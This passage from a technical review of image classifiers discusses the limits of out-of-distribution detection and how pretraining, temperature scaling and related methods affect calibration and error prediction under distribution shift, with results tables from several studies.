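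A classifier of cats and dogs can be very confident about an aeroplane that happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. A classifier can also be right to be unsure about an in-distribution image, since many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty-based scores separated such photographs from the out-of-distribution images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The models they tested included the largest DINOv2.

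Detection methods based on feature distances fail for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs as unlike the training data. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the training task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

To find out how much of the error comes from missing information, they trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and OOD images and tested it on new ones. A real detector has no OOD examples to train on, so they treat this classifier's performance as a practical upper limit. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD. They call this shortfall "irreducible", which is too strong because a nonlinear detector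 might separate some images that a linear one can't.

The actual detectors did considerably worse than this limit, including with DINOv2. One reason is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of OOD image and only add noise to the distance. For four supervised ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the OOD images, and directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist images.

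The argument applies only partly to self-supervised encoders, which are more likely to keep information that isn't needed to recognize the familiar classes. But keeping more information may also make irrelevant features a greater problem for them. This could help explain why MoCo's features did so poorly when the score had no labels to indicate which differences mattered.

Estimating the density of the familiar data doesn't avoid the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while OOD data have mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD, so its AUROC is about 86%. Treating larger numbers as more anomalous gives about 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the OOD data lie. Li and colleagues found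 a similar effect with ResNet-50 features. Making a density model fit the ImageNet data less well steadily improved detection.

Training a model on OOD images helps only if they resemble those it will later be given. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for a third class, meant for anything else. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

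Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar images can also make it less robust. When Li and colleagues used outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, detection improved for most unfamiliar classes, but accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. The method teaches a network to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, which can include blurred photographs of familiar classes such as cats. A hospital that receives slides from a new scanner may want a model to classify them correctly rather than flag them all. Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding which kinds of shift a model should handle and which it should flag before choosing a method.

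## Does self-supervised pretraining make a classifier's confidence more accurate?

Self-supervised pretraining has no consistent effect on calibration. Linear probes on some self-supervised encoders are better calibrated than a probe on a supervised encoder, but they are also more accurate. Their calibration advantage mostly disappears after fine-tuning. The method of training the final classifier on labels seems to affect its confidence more than the pretraining method does.

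A classifier's confidence comes from a head that learns from labels after pretraining. Doubling all of a linear head's weights and biases makes every prediction more confident without changing any predicted class. Pretraining therefore affects calibration only indirectly, through how well the features separate the classes and how those features change when the images change.

### Calibration after pretraining with labels

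In their study of pretraining with labels, Hendrycks and colleagues also compared the calibration of pretrained networks with that of networks trained from scratch. They pretrained on downsized ImageNet images, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 ImageNet classes they had left out of pretraining. They measured calibration by ECE, with 100 predictions in each bin.

| Dataset | ECE, no pretraining | ECE, pretraining with labels |
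|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.029 |

The choice of pretraining images made little difference. On a related measure that gives large gaps more weight, the error on CIFAR-10 was 0.064 without pretraining, 0.029 after pretraining on ImageNet and 0.031 after pretraining on photographs of places.

These results show that pretraining can improve calibration, but they don't show whether the pretraining needs labels to do so, because the experiment had no self-supervised encoder. The pretrained networks also trained on the final task for only 10 or 20 epochs at a low learning rate, while the others trained for 100. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep reducing its loss just by becoming more confident, which makes it overconfident on new images. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the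 shorter training on the final task.

### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides the score z_k of each class by a temperature T, so the probability of class k becomes

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 1. At a temperature T of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the first class gets a probability of 84%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 63%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%.

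Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest classification loss on held-out images. An overconfident classifier needs a temperature above 1, and an underconfident one needs a temperature below 1. The method can't help if a classifier is overconfident about cats and equally underconfident about dogs, because any temperature that improves one makes the other worse. It also assumes the held-out images resemble the ones the classifier will be used on.

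The benefits of temperature scaling and pretraining partly overlap, but combining them can still help. On Tiny ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the pretrained network's calibration error from 0.042 to 0.036 on the measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

### Fourteen encoders on ten datasets

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) made the broadest comparison of self-supervised and supervised encoders in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They downloaded 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised ResNet-50, all pretrained on ImageNet. They trained classifiers on ten other datasets, including both CIFAR sets and collections of aircraft, cars, flowers, food and pets, once with the encoders frozen and once with fine-tuning. They then averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over the datasets, before and after temperature scaling.

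Self-supervised encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy generally led to better-calibrated classifiers. With linear heads, several self-supervised encoders had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the supervised encoder, and some kept this advantage after temperature scaling. With fine-tuning, the supervised encoder had the lowest ECE of all 14 encoders before scaling, but DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV had lower ECEs than it did after scaling.

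The better-calibrated encoders were mostly also the more accurate ones. The next table gives accuracy for some of the encoders, averaged over the same ten datasets. InsDis is an early contrastive method that treats every image as its own class.

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Ten datasets, linear head | Ten datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsDis | 59.5% | 61.1% | 72.7% |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
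| SwAV | 75.3% | 77.4% | 85.4% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2% | 78.4% | 85.6% |
| Supervised | 77.2% | 72.8% | 84.6% |

An accurate classifier has less room to be overconfident. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE can't exceed the error rate. Overconfidence can produce an ECE of at most 0.05 at 95% accuracy, but up to 0.30 at 70% accuracy. The trend across the 13 encoders could therefore largely reflect better features in general, with no separate effect on confidence.

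But accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in calibration. The fine-tuned DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV models were slightly more accurate than the supervised one, but were better calibrated only after temperature scaling. Before scaling, they evidently had more of the overall over- or underconfidence that a single temperature can remove. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and calibration also weakened after scaling, so part of the original trend came from this error.

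Ericsson and colleagues penalized large weights in each linear head and used validation images to choose the penalty's strength separately for each encoder and dataset. A stronger penalty produces smaller weights and therefore lower confidence, so two encoders with equally good features could also differ in ECE just because their heads had different penalties. Temperature scaling should remove much of this difference, which makes the scaled results more informative about the encoders.

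Ericsson and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders may be better calibrated because they use more of the image. To find which regions mattered, they moved a mask across each picture and measured how much the features changed at each position. The supervised encoder was sensitive to smaller regions than the self-supervised ones, and in one photograph of an aircraft it responded mainly to the sky.

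This explanation accounts poorly for the trend among self-supervised encoders, because calibration was strongly related to ImageNet accuracy but the size of the sensitive region barely was (a correlation of 0.09). The pretrained models also differed in training length and augmentation, which Ericsson and colleagues couldn't control. Each classifier was tested on images from the dataset it had learned from, so the experiment doesn't show how calibration changes under distribution shift.

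### Does a contrastive loss improve calibration by itself?

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* compares two losses that both use labels, which helps to separate the effect of a contrastive loss from the effect of training without labels. One set of networks used the ordinary classification loss. The other used a contrastive loss that pulled images of the same class together, followed by a linear head. The table shows the ECE on ordinary ImageNet images and at three of the five severities of ImageNet-C, without temperature scaling.

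| Network | Loss | Ordinary | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.100 |
| ResNet-200 | Classification | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-200 | Contrastive | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.103 |

The contrastive loss improved the smaller network's calibration on ordinary images, but the advantage disappeared as the corruption increased. At the highest severity, the larger network's expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice as high with the contrastive loss as without it, even though its accuracy was also higher (45.7% against 43.1%).

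According to a figure caption in the same paper, calibration error doesn't increase with corruption for the contrastive loss, as it does for the classification loss. The table contradicts this for both networks. The caption may date from an earlier version, since the paper's change log notes that further tuning for accuracy made the ECE worse. Calibration therefore changed while the loss stayed essentially the same.

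The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The contrastive networks trained in two stages and used different optimisers, and each row describes a single kind of network. But the results give no reason to expect that a contrastive loss will keep a classifier calibrated on corrupted images.

### Underconfident models

Many older networks were overconfident, and distribution shift made them more so. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer models were instead underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. The models were ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers pretrained with masked image modelling.

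| Model | Training before the final stage on ImageNet | Confidence on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Labels, ImageNet-22K | Too low | Fell |
| BEiT | Masked images, then labels, ImageNet-22K | Too low | Fell |
| EVA | Masked images, ImageNet-22K | Too low | Fell |
| ViT | Labels, ImageNet-21K | Too high | Rose |
| Swin | None | Too high | Rose |
| ResNet-50 | None | Too high | Rose |

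ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-22K are two names for essentially the same large collection. The last column shows how each model's ECE changed from ordinary ImageNet to ImageNet-V2. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-C, the newer models' ECE also fell as the corruption became more severe, although their accuracy fell too.

On ordinary images, the newer models' expected calibration error (ECE) could be quite high. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single parameter, reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was general underconfidence, which that parameter could correct.

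ECE can fall under shift even if the model's confidence does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones any better. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every ordinary image a confidence of 80% and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. On blurred images its confidence drops to 65% and its accuracy to 60%, so its ECE is 0.05. Accuracy fell 15 points more than confidence, but the original 10 points of underconfidence offset most of that difference, leaving 5 points of overconfidence.

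The same cancellation explains why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. A temperature of about 0.63 raises this classifier's confidence on ordinary images from 80% to 90%, which makes it perfectly calibrated on them. On the blurred images, the same temperature raises its confidence from 65% to 73% and its ECE from 0.05 to 0.13.

Hekler and colleagues found this effect in EVA. They chose the temperature using ordinary ImageNet images, then applied it to ImageNet-C. Scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. Three more flexible methods also worsened its calibration at these levels, so the simplicity of temperature scaling was not the cause. Rescaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, whose images are much harder. It improved calibration on both datasets for the ResNet and the ViT, which started out overconfident.

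Cancellation only partly explains the newer models' performance. Their confidence also shifted less towards overconfidence than the older models' did, and they had a lower ECE under severe shift even after rescaling. A user who expects severe shift might still prefer to leave EVA unscaled, since scaling improves its results only when the new images are close to the old ones.

### Why masked pretraining can't take the credit

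Two of the three underconfident models had masked pretraining, but the third, ConvNeXt, learned entirely from labels, so masked pretraining is not necessary for underconfidence. BEiT also trained on the labels of the large ImageNet collection before its final stage, so its training wasn't purely self-supervised. EVA's masked pretraining used CLIP features as targets, which brought in information from captions.

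The way developers now train the final classifier is a more plausible explanation for the pattern than pretraining on a large labelled collection alone, because the older ViT had that pretraining too and was overconfident. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels to match. If 70% of the picture then shows a cat and 30% a dog, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3. Training often on such targets should make a network less likely to give any class a probability close to 1, even on ordinary pictures it recognises easily.

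Hekler and colleagues list augmentation, regularisation, network design and pretraining data among the possible causes, but they didn't test them separately. That would require training the same network on the same images with and without masked pretraining, then using the same training recipe for the labelled stage.

Their experiments on medical images also suggest that the pattern isn't a fixed property of the pretrained encoder. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ViT and the ResNet on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina, training the head first and then the whole network. The two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, so BEiT's masked pretraining didn't make up for the transformers' disadvantage.

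When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with classification error for all four models. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall. Temperature scaling worked about as well on ordinary skin images as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three medical datasets. Choosing a model for a hospital based on its ImageNet calibration is therefore risky.

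### Can confidence reveal which predictions are wrong?

Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy on average. A user who wants to send doubtful cases to a person needs confidence to separate individual correct predictions from wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Unlike in OOD detection, all the images belong to known classes.

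In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested this on several ImageNet models. Their shifted images came from ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The results below use ordinary softmax confidence.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, ImageNet | Mean AUROC, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 84.5% | 87.8% | 85.4% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 83.8% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
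| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 85.8% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Labels | 82.7% | 84.8% | 83.2% |

DINOv2's confidence predicted errors about as well as that of the supervised ViT and ConvNeXt. Small changes in supervised training had a larger effect than the difference between DINOv2 and the ViT. A second ViT-B/16 with the same design and pretraining images, but a different fine-tuning recipe, was slightly more accurate (85.1%), but its AUROC on ordinary ImageNet was only 86.5%.

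The mean for shifted images is a poor guide to natural shifts because 75 of its 77 test conditions are synthetic corruptions. The supervised ViT's AUROC was 82.7% on ImageNet-R and 68.4% on ImageNet-A. Its confidence was therefore less useful on the unusual photographs in ImageNet-A, where a warning signal was most needed.

Temperature scaling is unlikely to help much with this task. With two classes, it raises or lowers every confidence together without changing the ranking of predictions. With more classes, it can change the ranking slightly, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the scores of the losing classes are distributed.

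Shin and Kim instead combined confidence with information from the encoder's features. Their method, CANARY, works in four steps:

1. Collect the features of the training images that the model classified correctly, and find the directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from the features of every image. Shin and Kim found that these directions mostly repeat what the confidence already conveys.
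3. For a new image, measure the distance from what remains of its features to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class.
4. Convert the confidence and the distance into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images, and combine them.

If s_m is the percentile for confidence and s_r the one for how typical the remaining features are, the combined score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

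For DINOv2, the weight w set using validation data was 0.95, so the distance made only a small correction. For example, an image with a confidence percentile of 0.60 scores −0.49 if its typicality is 0.90 and −0.60 if its typicality is 0.10. The lower score is about the same as that of an image with a typicality of 0.90 and a confidence percentile of 0.53.

CANARY raised DINOv2's mean AUROC on shifted images from 85.19% to 85.38% and improved it in all 77 conditions. An older method that adds the magnitude of the feature vector did slightly better, at 85.50%. The improvements show that DINOv2's features contain some information about errors that softmax confidence misses, but these methods can use very little of it. CANARY helped the supervised EfficientNet-B4 more, raising its AUROC from 83.2% to 84.1%, though its confidence predicted errors less well to begin with.

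### Overconfidence on cloudy satellite images

Satellite images are a harder test because clouds can hide much of what a classifier needs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues compared 16 frozen encoders on satellite and aerial images. Some had learned from satellite or aerial images, mostly by reconstructing hidden parts or matching a teacher network. The rest had learned from ordinary photographs, mostly with labels, and included one DINOv3 model. For classification, the researchers added a linear head to each encoder.

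On clear images, the satellite and general encoders had similar accuracy and calibration. Under simulated shifts, the satellite encoders became more overconfident than the general ones at every level of severity. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour channels, the expected calibration error on clear images was 0.023 for the satellite encoders and 0.024 for the general ones. At the third level of cloud severity, it rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones.

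Lehmann and colleagues trace the difference to how the features respond to corruption. The satellite encoders' features changed less but lost just as much information about the task. A linear head computes its confidence from the features alone, so when they hardly change, neither does its confidence. Insensitivity to clouds is useful only if the features still carry enough information to identify what lies underneath.

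This comparison can't separate the effect of self-supervised pretraining from the effect of the training images. The satellite encoders were mostly self-supervised and the general ones mostly supervised, but the two groups also learned from different images, which could explain the apparent evidence against self-supervision. Several of the satellite encoders also combine more than one objective, which makes it even harder to attribute the effect to reconstruction or any other method.

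Standard remedies such as temperature scaling and averaging several classifiers did not counteract the loss of calibration under shift. Replacing the linear head with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. When the classifier was allowed to decline to answer if its confidence was low, it still answered almost every time at the highest cloud severity, though its average accuracy had fallen to 15%.

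### Uncertainty estimates from the encoder

Softmax confidence isn't available until someone has trained a head on the new task. Some researchers therefore attach an uncertainty estimate to the pretrained encoder, so that the estimate can be reused on new datasets along with the features. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) built the URL benchmark to test such estimates. They pretrained networks on ImageNet with eleven kinds of uncertainty estimate and applied them to eight other datasets.

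For each test image, the benchmark finds the image with the most similar features and checks whether the two belong to the same class. It then uses an AUROC to measure whether uncertainty is higher for images whose nearest neighbour is from a different class. It needs no classifier for the new classes and uses labels only to score the result.

Uncertainty estimates based on ImageNet class probabilities did worse than those that predict the model's loss directly or describe the uncertainty of the features. An ImageNet classifier can be unsure which of its 1,000 classes fits a photograph of an unfamiliar bird, even if its features separate that bird well from other species, so its uncertainty about those classes is a poor guide to the new task. Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that making uncertainty estimates transfer well was still an open problem.

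In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (2024), Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues developed the approach based on predicting the loss. A small network u receives the encoder's features f(x) and learns to predict the classification loss L_class(x) by minimising

( u(f(x)) − L_class(x) )²

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 for a clear photograph and 0.1 for a blurred one, the losses are 0.22 and 2.30. The small network learns to give the blurred photograph the higher value without being given its label. In earlier versions, the two training objectives could change the encoder in conflicting ways. Kirchhof and colleagues prevented this by not letting the uncertainty objective change the encoder. They could then compute the features once and store them, which made training up to 180 times faster and allowed them to use ImageNet-21K.

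The resulting estimates also worked on datasets that the network hadn't trained on. They mainly captured *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, such as from blur or bad cropping, and didn't capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can therefore receive a low uncertainty estimate, so these estimates don't replace OOD detection.

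Unlike softmax confidence, such an estimate can be used to spot a poor image before anyone has chosen the classes or collected labels. But it predicts the loss on the pretraining task, not the probability of being right on the new one. It can therefore be used to rank images, but turning it into a calibrated confidence still requires labelled data. The 2024 module also learned from class labels. The same design could be added to a frozen self-supervised encoder, but its success with supervised encoders doesn't show that the estimates would be as good.
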